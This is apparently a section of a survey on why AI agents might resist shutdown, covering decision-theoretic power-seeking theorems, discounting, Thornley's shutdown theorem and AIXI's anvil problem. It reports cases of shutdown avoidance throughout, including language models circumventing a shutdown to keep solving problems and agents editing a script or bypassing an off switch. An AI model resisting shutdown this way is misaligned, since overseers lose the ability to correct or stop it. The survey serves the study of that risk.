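*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses decision theory instead of reinforcement learning. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. We know nothing about these numbers, so Gallow treats them as random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as the same distance below it, and learning one reveals nothing about the others. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then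 equally likely to prefer either one.

Gallow's result is consistent with the figure of 3 in 4 because it compares single plans. The corridor example has four plans, one for shutdown and one for each room. Sia prefers shutdown to any given room half the time, but it chooses shutdown only if it prefers it to all three rooms, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow accepts this effect and concludes that Sia is biased towards acts that leave more choices for later. For example, if a game offers Sia a different prize on each of ten successive days and ends when Sia takes one, Sia takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to the other nine.

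Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, and gives the example of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to nine rounds there are ten plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. If all ten are equally likely, Sia has a 9 in 10 chance of playing at least one round.

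Gallow draws desires at random, which can make death attractive. Suppose instead that death always brings 0, each safe option has its own lasting reward drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and a very patient agent can play at most one round. It plays if 5/6 of the second reward exceeds the first, which has a probability of 5/12, or about 42%. The probability would be 50% if death had a random reward like the others, so fixing death at 0 makes the agent somewhat more cautious. But if the agent may play a second round for a third reward, surviving the first gives it a wider choice, and the probability that it plays the first rises to about 51%.

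Gallow also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it is rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time. Avoiding shutdown can also reduce an agent's reward. In the corridor example, a one-off reduction matters little to a very patient agent. But if rewards run from 0 to 1 and guarding its machine takes 0.25 off the agent's reward at every step for ever, the agent's chance of avoiding shutdown falls from 75% to about 50%.

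### When a living agent can do whatever a dead one could

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the original claim. Tarsney also gives the agent a random goal, this time over a finite set of final outcomes. Tarsney assumes that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is, that every range of goals has a nonzero probability, and that the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney defines power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities.

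A dead agent can do nothing, so death leaves it with a single lottery over outcomes. Tarsney supposes, with what he calls "a modicum of idealization", that a living agent could bring about the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival then offers everything death does, and usually more. For example, suppose that after the agent's death three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that the living agent could move 5 percentage points from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three equally, it can do better by staying alive and moving 5 points from the worst outcome to the best. Under these conditions, a random agent almost surely prefers survival.

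That is a much stronger result than 3 in 4, and the difference comes from assuming that an agent can get whatever shutdown would give it by staying on and doing nothing. This assumption doesn't hold in the corridor example, where no room gives the agent what shutdown would have. It is plausible for many goals about the outside world, such as the number of trees in a forest. It can fail for a reward maximiser, because if an agent earns −0.7 per step whatever it does, staying alive and idle cannot give it the 0 it would get from being deleted.

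Tarsney also shows that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can either rule one out and leave the other two equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 should rule out the third, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 4/5. If it values one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, it should raise the probability of the one it values, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2. Which choice is more likely therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

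The same difficulty arises when an agent can survive only by giving up something else. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since they give up little, than about agents in a world where many others hold power and seeking it is risky.

### Training does not draw goals at random

All these results treat an agent's unknown goals as random, but developers don't choose goals that way. Thorstad considers an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. Most ways of shuffling these values among the states would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and who could not easily have had the two values reversed.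 Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. When critics questioned Gallow's way of spreading probabilities over desires, Gallow replied that it was the most natural one and asked which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says most goals favour survival, because "most" has no meaning without some way of counting goals.

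Krakovna and Kramar try to bring training into the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider all the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, and suppose the agent has learned one of them at random. For example, training might fix the reward of every state the agent has met, while the corridor and its rooms are new. All four rewards are then undetermined, so the earlier calculation applies. They show that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in the new situation, and that the share of goals that lead it to do so grows with γ.

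The result assumes that rewards are non-negative and that the agent is in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it encountered in training. It also assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training. This last assumption is the most doubtful, because a system that has learned to accept shutdown in many settings may well do the same in a new one. Training could also make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown, if it mostly rewarded long tasks that the agent can finish only by staying on.

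The dispute continued through 2025 and 2026. Replying to critics of their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still maintain that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek self-preservation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) answers that the argument needs stronger premises to show that shutting AI systems down will be catastrophically difficult. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts the theorems but says they describe tendencies across possible goals and imply nothing about any particular agent. It also notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

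### What the theorems license

The theorems support a default expectation that an agent with an unknown goal is more likely than not to avoid shutdown. This holds if the agent plans far ahead, can avoid shutdown while giving up little, and has more ways to go on than to stop, and if nothing is known about how its goal arose. The exact chance depends on further assumptions. With three rooms, it is 3 in 4 if deletion has a random reward, and 7 in 8 if deletion brings 0 and each room is as likely to be bad as good. Tarsney's assumption about doing nothing brings it close to 1.

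Modest knowledge of the goal can override the default, such as knowing that deletion brings a reward of 0 and every other reward is negative. Someone who knows the whole reward function doesn't need the theorems, because they can compute the value of continuing directly. Evidence about behaviour can also replace the default. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that only 5.1% of 1,680 test runs contained the kind of shortcut that instrumental convergence predicts.

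The default also concerns only shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would go on to gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad objects that they give little argument for this step. The theorems do not distinguish between an agent that avoids shutdown to keep helping people and one that avoids it to harm them.

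## How does discounting future rewards change the answer?

By default, we should expect an agent with an unknown goal to avoid shutdown only if it plans far ahead. If we know an agent's rewards, we can calculate exactly how much its patience matters from how much reward it would give up now to stay alive.

### The price of cancelling a deletion

Suppose that an agent earns 1 per step for ever, and that its operators will delete it n steps from now. It still receives the rewards of the present step and of the n−1 steps after it, so the deletion costs it only the rewards from step n onwards:

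γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γⁿ/(1−γ)

This is the most present reward the agent would give up to cancel the deletion permanently, provided no copy exists whose rewards it also counts.

| Discount factor γ | Deletion in 1 step | In 10 steps | In 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 90.4 | 60.5 |

The discount factor γ matters more the further away the deletion is. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the reward an agent would give up to avoid deletion by 11 if the deletion is at the next step, but by more than 1,000 if it is fifty steps away. This amount is also proportional to the reward per step, so an agent that earns 0.3 per step would give up 0.3 times as much as one that earns 1. An agent that earns −0.7 per step would give up reward to ensure its deletion.

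An agent that earns only 1 per step may have to forgo all reward for a while to avoid deletion. If it earns nothing until the deletion date, it loses (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which is less than the γⁿ/(1−γ) it would gain by surviving whenever γⁿ is above one half. This limit on n matches what Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls the effective horizon, the number of steps it takes for half of the total discount weight to pass. It equals ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. The agent would therefore sacrifice everything it could earn before the deletion date if that date fell within its effective horizon.

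These figures assume that the agent must act now or never. If it can act later by giving up the same amount of reward, it does better to wait, because discounting shrinks that loss too. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the deletion is fifty steps away and cancelling it means giving up 2 units of reward. Cancelling today isn't worthwhile, because it is worth only 0.05 units. But the agent can plan to cancel at the last moment, when the deletion is one step away and cancelling it is worth 9 units. A distant deletion date keeps an impatient agent from resisting only if its one chance to resist also comes early.

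The more patient an agent is, the smaller its loss from a pause compared with its loss from deletion. If discounting follows clock time, an agent loses (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ) in discounted reward from a ten-step pause that starts now. At γ = 0.99 this is 9.6, less than a tenth of what it would lose from immediate deletion. At γ = 0.5 it loses 1.998 from the pause and 2 from deletion, so a very impatient agent has almost as much reason to resist a pause as to resist deletion.

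Being more patient can make an agent choose deletion over survival. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains an example in which one option gives a reward of 10 immediately and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the second option is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If the first option also ended in deletion, an agent with γ in that range would choose to survive to get the 50. An agent with a higher γ would choose deletion because it gives more weight to the loss that follows.

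### A discount factor and a risk of death

Reading γ as the chance that an agent continues after each step works because discounting and a constant risk of death enter value in the same way. If an agent has a probability s of surviving each step, it is still there to collect the reward t steps from now with probability sᵗ. Its expected discounted value is therefore

1 + sγ + (sγ)² + … = 1/(1−sγ)

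Only the product of s and γ matters, so reducing s by some factor has the same effect as reducing γ by that factor. Lattimore and Hutter give this equivalence as one philosophical justification for geometric discounting, the usual kind, in which γ is constant (*Time Consistent Discounting*, 2011).

Discounting and risk lead to different behaviour once an agent can change the risk. Suppose one agent has γ = 0.9 and no risk of death, while another doesn't discount but faces a 10% risk of death per step. Both receive a reward of 1 per step, and both are offered a stronger lock for the server room that halves any risk of death. The lock would cut the second agent's risk to 5% and raise its value from 10 to 20, so it would give up as much as 10 units of reward to get it. The first agent would give up nothing, because it has no risk to reduce. It also has no reason to raise its γ, because it would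 judge the change by its present γ, and by that standard a more patient successor could at best make the same choices and would often make worse ones.

Operators could not replace a low discount factor with random deletions, because the risk of deletion gives an agent a reason to interfere with the process that selects when to delete it. An agent that faces a 10% chance of deletion per step will trade early rewards against late ones as though γ were 0.9, but it will also have this reason to interfere. Many real agents would both discount future rewards and face some risk of deletion. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 per step and a 1% risk of deletion per step, the expected discounted reward is 16.8. Removing the risk raises it to 20, so the agent would give up as much as 3.2 in reward to remove it.

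Control theorists study problems in which the risk depends entirely on what the agent does. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009), a controller tries to reach a target before it enters a "cemetery set" of states that end the process. One application is air traffic control, where the target is a destination and the cemetery set represents a collision. The method uses no discount factor. A state's value is 1 at the target and 0 in the cemetery set. Every other state's value is the highest expected value at the next step that any action gives.

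Discounting can make a reward-maximising agent more willing to risk destruction. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its target. It can get there in one step with a 20% chance of destruction, or in twenty steps with a 0.5% chance at each. The slow route succeeds about 90% of the time and the fast one 80%, so a robot that doesn't discount takes the slow route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the slow route is worth 0.74 and the fast one 0.79, so the robot accepts about twice the risk of destruction to save nineteen steps.

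### Short-sighted agents, fixed episodes and average reward

At γ = 0, an agent values only the reward of the present step. It would give up no present reward to prevent its deletion at the next step, and it would accept that deletion for an extra 0.01 of reward now. It still has a reason to avoid an action that kills it before the present reward arrives. The theorem by Martin and colleagues that AIMU avoids certain immediate death when rewards are never negative therefore doesn't depend on the agent valuing future rewards.

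Other agents count future rewards only up to a certain point. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes finite-horizon tasks, which last for a fixed number of steps, from episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state. In a task of 100 undiscounted steps, our agent would give up 99 units of reward to cancel a deletion due in one step, 50 to cancel one due in fifty, and nothing to cancel one due at the end. It gains nothing by surviving past the end of the task. In an episodic task, the agent may gain by making the task last longer. If it earns 1 per step until it reaches the terminal state, it can collect more reward by staying away from that state, just as it can by avoiding deletion.

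At the other extreme, an agent may maximise its average reward over an endless future. This average is 1 if the agent keeps receiving a reward of 1 per step forever, and 0 if it is ever deleted. Losing a finite amount of reward, whether all at once or over a million steps, does not change the average. The agent would therefore give up any finite amount of reward to cancel a deletion, however far away.

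An average-reward agent may not hurry to defend itself against deletion. Hutter gives the example of an agent whose only reward comes when it switches from one action to another, and is (k−1)/k if it switches at step k. Waiting always raises the reward slightly, so an agent with a lifetime of m steps switches at step m. As the lifetime grows without limit, the agent never switches, which Hutter summarises as "immortal agents are lazy". Likewise, an average-reward agent that knows when it will be deleted loses nothing by postponing its defence, as long as it acts in time.

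Hutter also proves that if the long-run average and the discounted value (divided by the total remaining weight) both converge, they converge to the same number, for any discount whose weights never rise and have a finite sum. This result compares performance in the very distant future, so the two kinds of agent can still choose differently today. If an agent must give up 1 unit of reward to cancel a deletion fifty steps away, and can only do so now, the average-reward agent cancels it and the agent with γ = 0.9 does not.

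### When the agent's plans change

Under geometric discounting, the ratio between the weights of two future rewards stays the same as they come closer, so an agent that prefers one of them continues to prefer it. Other kinds of discounting often lack this property. Lattimore and Hutter contrast it with the many people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An agent whose preferences reverse in this way is time-inconsistent.

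Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of t steps a weight of 1/(1+κt), can cause such reversals. Suppose that κ is 1 and that an agent, if still running, will earn 2 at step 10, −3 at step 11, and nothing after that. At step 0, continuing to run is worth 2/11 − 3/12, or about −0.07, so the agent prefers to be deleted before step 10. At step 10, continuing to run is worth 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, so the agent now has a reason to resist deletion, and a prediction based on its preferences at step 0 would be wrong.

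Lattimore and Hutter let the discount weights depend on the agent's age as well as on the delay before a reward. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, at each age, its weights for the remaining steps are the original weights multiplied by a single constant. If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting meets this condition, a result they trace to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

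Lattimore and Hutter's worst case is an agent that always counts just the present reward and the next one. It can collect only one reward, which is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At each step it prefers to wait one more, so it waits for ever and gets nothing. An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also look one move further each time they move, but they note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because most games don't offer rewards of this kind.

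An agent that knows its preferences will change can prepare for the change. Lattimore and Hutter treat its later selves as opponents in a game, and show that there is always at least one plan that no later self has a reason to abandon. The agent may also accept some loss to restrict what its later selves can do. In the hyperbolic example, it has a reason at step 0 to help the operators make the off switch tamper-proof, and a reason at step 10 to bypass it.

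An agent that discounts consistently, and so never departs from its plan, can still change how much it values survival as it ages. Hutter describes a discount that gives the reward at age k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the effective horizon equal to the agent's age. With this discount, an agent of age k that earns 1 per step would accept an immediate loss of up to k(k+1)/(k+n) in reward to cancel a deletion n steps ahead. For a deletion fifty steps ahead, that is 0.04 at age 1 and 67 at age 100. A test early in the agent's life would therefore give little idea of how hard it would later resist deletion.

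An unknown risk of death has a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that the expected risk falls as time passes, so the agent should adjust its preferences. For example, an agent might think its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 50% or 99%. It would then estimate its chance of surviving the next step at 74.5%. If it is still running after ten steps, that estimate rises to about 99%, and it has reason to plan much further ahead. This adjustment is consistent in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, because surviving multiplies all the remaining weights by the same constant.

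### Thornley's theorem on patience

The price formula covers agents that maximise a discounted sum. The philosopher Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), proves a related result for a wider class of agents. Thornley assigns a number, or utility, to how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, and doesn't assume that the agent adds these numbers up. The theorem has four general premises:

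- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- If two futures have the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time, the agent is indifferent between them.
- For any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

The last condition is minimal patience, which means that there is at least one trade where the agent would give up an amount e of utility now to gain k times e later, and would refuse an extra e now if it meant losing l times e later.

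The proof compares a future in which the agent stays on with one in which it earns the same at first and then shuts down. If the agent prefers to stay on, then because it is patient, it would like even better to stay on and give up e now for more later. By transitivity, it also prefers that sacrifice to shutting down. If the agent prefers to shut down, it also prefers shutting down to staying on with an extra e now and a worse future, so it forgoes e to shut down. An indifferent agent would do both. More patient agents accept smaller values of k and l, so they will give up more now for a given later gain or loss.

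Thornley's example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. A reward maximiser needs only a discount factor γ above 50/101, or about 0.495, to have this preference. Suppose the agent is also indifferent between shutting down at the second step and staying on for that step, discovering nothing, and then shutting down. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and shutting down at the second. It would therefore use the first step to prevent the shutdown instead of finding 50 facts.

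The general theorem is slightly weaker than its summary suggests. An agent that gives up e to stay on also receives k times e more later than it would have by carrying on, so the theorem doesn't prove that it would give up e for survival alone. This makes no difference in the facts example, because all 101 facts depend on surviving. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent will make a sacrifice to prevent shutdown or to cause it. For a reward maximiser, that depends on whether its discounted future is worth more or less than zero.

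In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that Thornley's framework leaves out what an agent learns when somebody asks it to shut down. A serious request is evidence that continuing may end badly, and an agent that cares about what people want may also care about the request itself. Suppose that after a request, our agent believes with probability p that it will earn −1 per step instead of 1. Continuing is then worth (1−2p)/(1−γ), which is negative for any γ if p is above one half. In that case, a patient agent would give up more reward than an impatient one to be shut down. This applies to a pure reward maximiser only if the request is evidence about the agent's own rewards, which a warning about harm to others may not be.

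### Does impatience make an agent safe?

Thornley considers making agents impatient a promising idea, but says that an agent that ignored everything after the next step would appear to us to be "flailing wildly". Making the agent patient enough to be more useful also increases how much it would give up to influence its shutdown. According to *The shutdown problem*, the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering would actually require the agent to give up more than that.

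Preventing the agent from interfering with its deletion may be difficult even with a low γ. At γ = 0.5, an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step will give up as much as 1 to cancel a deletion at the next step, or as much as 100 if it earns 100 per step. If it can interfere by editing one line of a script, it may lose almost no reward by doing so, and any γ above zero is enough to make interfering worthwhile. The protection from a low γ also depends on how long a step lasts. An effective horizon of 69 steps is about a minute for an agent that acts once a second and more than two months for one that acts once a day.

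An agent may have a reason to resist shutdown even if it cares only about its present task. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models circumvented the shutdown and answered more problems. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish the task and shutdown would have interrupted it. The experiment doesn't show what the models were maximising, but an agent that cared only about the next few answers would have had enough reason to avoid shutdown.

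A trained system does not necessarily discount future rewards by the γ used in its training. During training, γ determines how much credit an action gets for later rewards, and engineers often choose it for technical reasons. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that discounting makes training more stable by reducing the errors and random variation that distant rewards bring into learning. Thornley's theorem, however, concerns how patient an agent is after training.

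An agent trained with γ = 0, which gives future rewards no weight, can still learn to act in ways that increase them. Krueger and colleagues showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) by training simple agents on a game that an agent plays against its own future self. Defecting always increases the present reward but lowers the next one, so a short-sighted agent should always defect. Some learning methods nevertheless produced agents that cooperated.

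*Scheming AIs* (2023) explains how an agent trained only on immediate reward can still learn to benefit its future self. Its example uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. Suppose that defecting adds 1 to the present reward and that having cooperated at the previous step adds 3. An agent that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it usually records a reward of about 3 when it cooperates again. If its occasional defections come in runs, most of them follow another defection, and it usually records about 1 for defecting. The agent therefore learns to cooperate, even though defecting would give it more reward at any given step.

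Training can reward foresight more directly. The method in *MONA* (2025) optimises each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward can include an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. If the overseer approved of steps that keep the agent available for later work, the agent could learn to take them. If an agent came to treat staying on as rewarding in itself, it would have a reason to stay on for the present step even at γ = 0. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes this kind of confusion. *Non-myopia stories* adds that a system trained to be short-sighted might imitate people, who plan ahead.

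Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested how well language models and other agents generalise from short tasks to long ones. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained web-browsing agents with limits of 5, 10 or 20 steps. In later tests, the agent trained with a limit of 5 often stopped too early, even though it could have continued for much longer. This fits the hope that short training produces short-sighted systems.

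Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found the opposite pattern. Longer horizons alone made training unstable, because it became harder to find successful sequences of actions and to tell which actions had contributed to success. Models trained with reduced horizons learned more reliably and later did better on longer versions of the tasks. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that, with certain algorithms, agents that practised reaching nearby goals also got better at reaching distant ones.

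These experiments measure how well a system performs long tasks, not how much weight it gives to future rewards. An agent that can carry out a hundred-step plan may still give up nothing now for a reward a hundred steps away. None of the three measured what a system would sacrifice to avoid deletion. They do show that a short training horizon doesn't guarantee short-horizon behaviour, and that the outcome depends on the method and the task.

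Other researchers have tried to measure language models' time preferences directly, usually by offering a choice between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, and that the fit improved with model size. If the same curve applied to a model's own plans, its attitude to a future shutdown could reverse as the time approached. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that the choices of most models it tested did not fit any standard form of discounting.

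It is also unclear whose patience these choices reflect. *EconEvals* (2025) prompts the model to choose on behalf of a user. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one model's quoted explanation for an apparently impatient answer was that it had no preference of its own and had estimated what a typical person would choose. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but this explanation is plausible because these systems learn from human text. A more direct test would let a model give up some of its task score to cancel a shutdown, and vary how many steps away the shutdown was.

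## Can an agent learn from experience that it can be deleted?

An agent gives up reward to cancel a deletion only if it expects one. AIMU knows the risk, but AIXI has to estimate it from its history, which never includes its own deletion because every entry comes from a step that it survived. A robot that survives a fall from a cliff records the fall, but if the fall destroys the robot, it has no later step at which to record anything.

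### How survival changes the odds

Like any Bayesian learner, AIXI changes the weight of a hypothesis according to how probable that hypothesis made the latest input. In the earlier environment, one input has a probability of 0.6, another has 0.3, and the missing 0.1 is the probability of death. Normalisation divides both numbers by their sum of 0.9, giving 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to 1, so the resulting environment is safe but otherwise the same as the risky one. Either input is 0.9 times as probable in the risky environment as in the safe one, so each input AIXI receives multiplies the odds of "risky" against "safe" by 0.9.

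If the agent runs this risk at every step, surviving 20 steps multiplies the odds that it is in the risky environment by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and surviving 50 steps multiplies them by about 0.005. An agent that started with even odds assigns the risky environment a probability of 11% after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50. Its estimate of the risk per step falls from 5% to 1.1% and then to 0.05%, while the true risk stays at 10%.

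This affects how much reward the agent would give up to remove the risk. At γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the expected discounted reward over an unlimited lifetime is 10 without the risk and about 5.3 with it. AIMU would therefore give up as much as 4.7 to remove the risk, however long it had already survived. The learning agent, if it had a single chance to remove the risk, would give up as much as 2.4 at the start, 0.5 after 20 steps and 0.02 after 50.

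The agent's reasoning is sound. If 1,000 such agents start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about 122 of the first group and all of the second are still running after 20 steps. So 11% of the survivors are in the risky environment, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. The 878 deletions are strong evidence of danger, but no survivor's history includes them. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

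### Three theorems about a long life

Martin and colleagues prove (Theorem 9) that in a safe, computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. This estimate is the amount by which AIXI's predicted probabilities fall short of adding up to 1. The proof uses a standard result that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities. In a safe environment those add up to 1, so the shortfall tends to zero.

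Theorem 10 generalises the example with the factor of 0.9. It assumes that AIXI's hypotheses include both the true, risky environment and its safe twin. Each time the agent survives a step that could have killed it, the odds of the true environment against the safe twin fall, and they never rise again.

By Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, even in a risky environment. The proof sums, over all time, the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's. This sum cannot exceed a constant that depends on the length of the shortest program for the twin, so the differences must shrink to zero.

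With a constant risk of 10% per step, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, so no agent reaches the limit in Theorem 11. The effect can also be slow to appear. If the program for the risky environment is ten bits shorter than the one for its twin, the risky environment starts with 1,024 times the weight. Each step the agent survives multiplies these odds by 0.9, so they take 66 steps to become even, and fewer than one agent in a thousand would survive that long.

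### An agent that never jumps

Theorem 11 concerns only the actions that the agent takes. In Martin and colleagues' cliff example, one action is always safe and the other, jumping, is always fatal. AIXI keeps taking the safe action. On that path, the deadly environment and a version in which the jump is harmless predict the same inputs, so the relative odds AIXI gives them never change. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live for ever but not necessarily that it is immortal. To become sure that it is immortal, it would have to take risks and survive them.

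AIXI's caution at the cliff therefore comes from its starting weights, and experience does not support or correct that caution. If those weights favoured programs that predict a large reward at the bottom, AIXI would jump.

Some other learning agents would eventually jump, whatever their starting weights, unless they lost the ability to. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep testing every option, because in some environments the best rewards come only after actions that look bad. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers almost maximal reward for ever, any given event either happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to cause it. The agent therefore either destroys itself or loses the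 ability to do so, and losing that ability would severely handicap an advanced agent in the real world. A destroyed agent still counts as optimal by this standard, because no policy could do better once the agent has been destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. If the mentor already knows which actions would get the agent deleted, neither of them has to try those actions to find out.

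### The anvil problem

AIXI can assign a probability to its inputs stopping, but it has no hypothesis in which they stop because something destroyed the machine running it. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can simulate AIXI, so none of them can describe what happens to AIXI's computation when, for example, an anvil lands on the computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not think that the game is simulating him.

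This is known as the anvil problem. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents it as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. A robot controlled by an approximation of AIXI might expect to keep seeing the laboratory after an anvil crushed the robot, or even to see better without the camera lens in the way.

The defender in *The Problem with AIXI* suggests including programs that halt among AIXI's hypotheses. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the whole history and then halts is more complicated than one that reproduces it and continues, so AIXI would give it less weight, even after repeated injuries.

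Theorem 11 supports Bensinger's conclusion for actions that AIXI takes regularly. For an action it has never taken, such as dropping the anvil, the conclusion depends on whether the programs that keep producing outputs afterwards are shorter than those that stop, and nobody has proved that the programs that continue always have most of the weight. AIXI's usual hypotheses already include programs that stop producing outputs, and the cliff example shows that AIXI can keep giving them significant weight.

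It is also unclear whether AIXI's missing probability represents death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. A program may stop making predictions even though the world carries on. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next, and they consider an agent that assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this agent behaves as if the missing probability were the chance of death and death gave zero reward.

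The two readings can lead to different choices if the lowest possible reward is above zero. In one of their examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance each time that no further input arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing inputs mean death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If they mean ignorance, the worst continuation still brings 1 per step, so always taking the risk is worth 4/3 and the agent does that instead.

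### Can evidence fill the gap?

AIXI might still learn to avoid anvils without understanding what they would do to it. Its designers could lower its reward whenever it came near something dangerous, much as pain protects people who know little about anatomy. *The Problem with AIXI* raises several objections:

- Some dangers give no warning, so there is no gradual approach to punish.
- The agent learns what its programmers consider deadly, which may not be what is deadly.
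- Past punishments have always ended, so the agent has no reason to expect an endless loss of reward.
- The agent may notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near a button, and test what happens when nobody is there.

Another suggestion is to damage the machine slightly and reversibly. In the dialogue, engineers put a magnet on a fuse, and the robot's right arm slows down. AIXI survives such tests, so after enough of them it could learn which changes to its hardware disrupt its movements. A simple law that covered all the small disruptions might well also predict that crushing the computer would stop the robot from moving at all. AIXI would then expect being crushed to end its influence over its rewards.

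Bensinger objects that AIXI could learn all this and still treat its decisions as separate from the machinery that carries them out. It might then expect to keep acting on the world in some other way after the machinery was gone. Similarly, people who believe in an immortal soul accept that brain damage impairs thinking and still expect to think after death.

People also learn about death by watching others die and inferring that all similar beings, including themselves, can die. AIXI cannot place itself in a class of similar machines, because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. If it watched an anvil destroy an identical machine, its own inputs would continue, and it would treat the destruction as just another event in its environment.

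Readers of Bensinger's essay suggested ways around this. In one, several machines can read each other's inputs and rewards, so when an anvil hits one, the others receive garbage from it. If a single short program explained both the others' inputs and an agent's own, the agent could infer what an anvil would do to its own inputs. In another, one agent runs on many machines in different places and finds that it can no longer see or act in a place after somebody destroys the machine there. Both suggestions are plausible, but they show only that AIXI could learn to predict the loss of inputs or influence in a carefully arranged setting.

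### Putting the agent inside the world

Other researchers have changed the model so that the world contains the agent. In their work on self-modification, Orseau and Ring let an agent rewrite its own code. Ring and Orseau explain that even if nothing else can overwrite its code, such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into a program that no longer pursues its goal.

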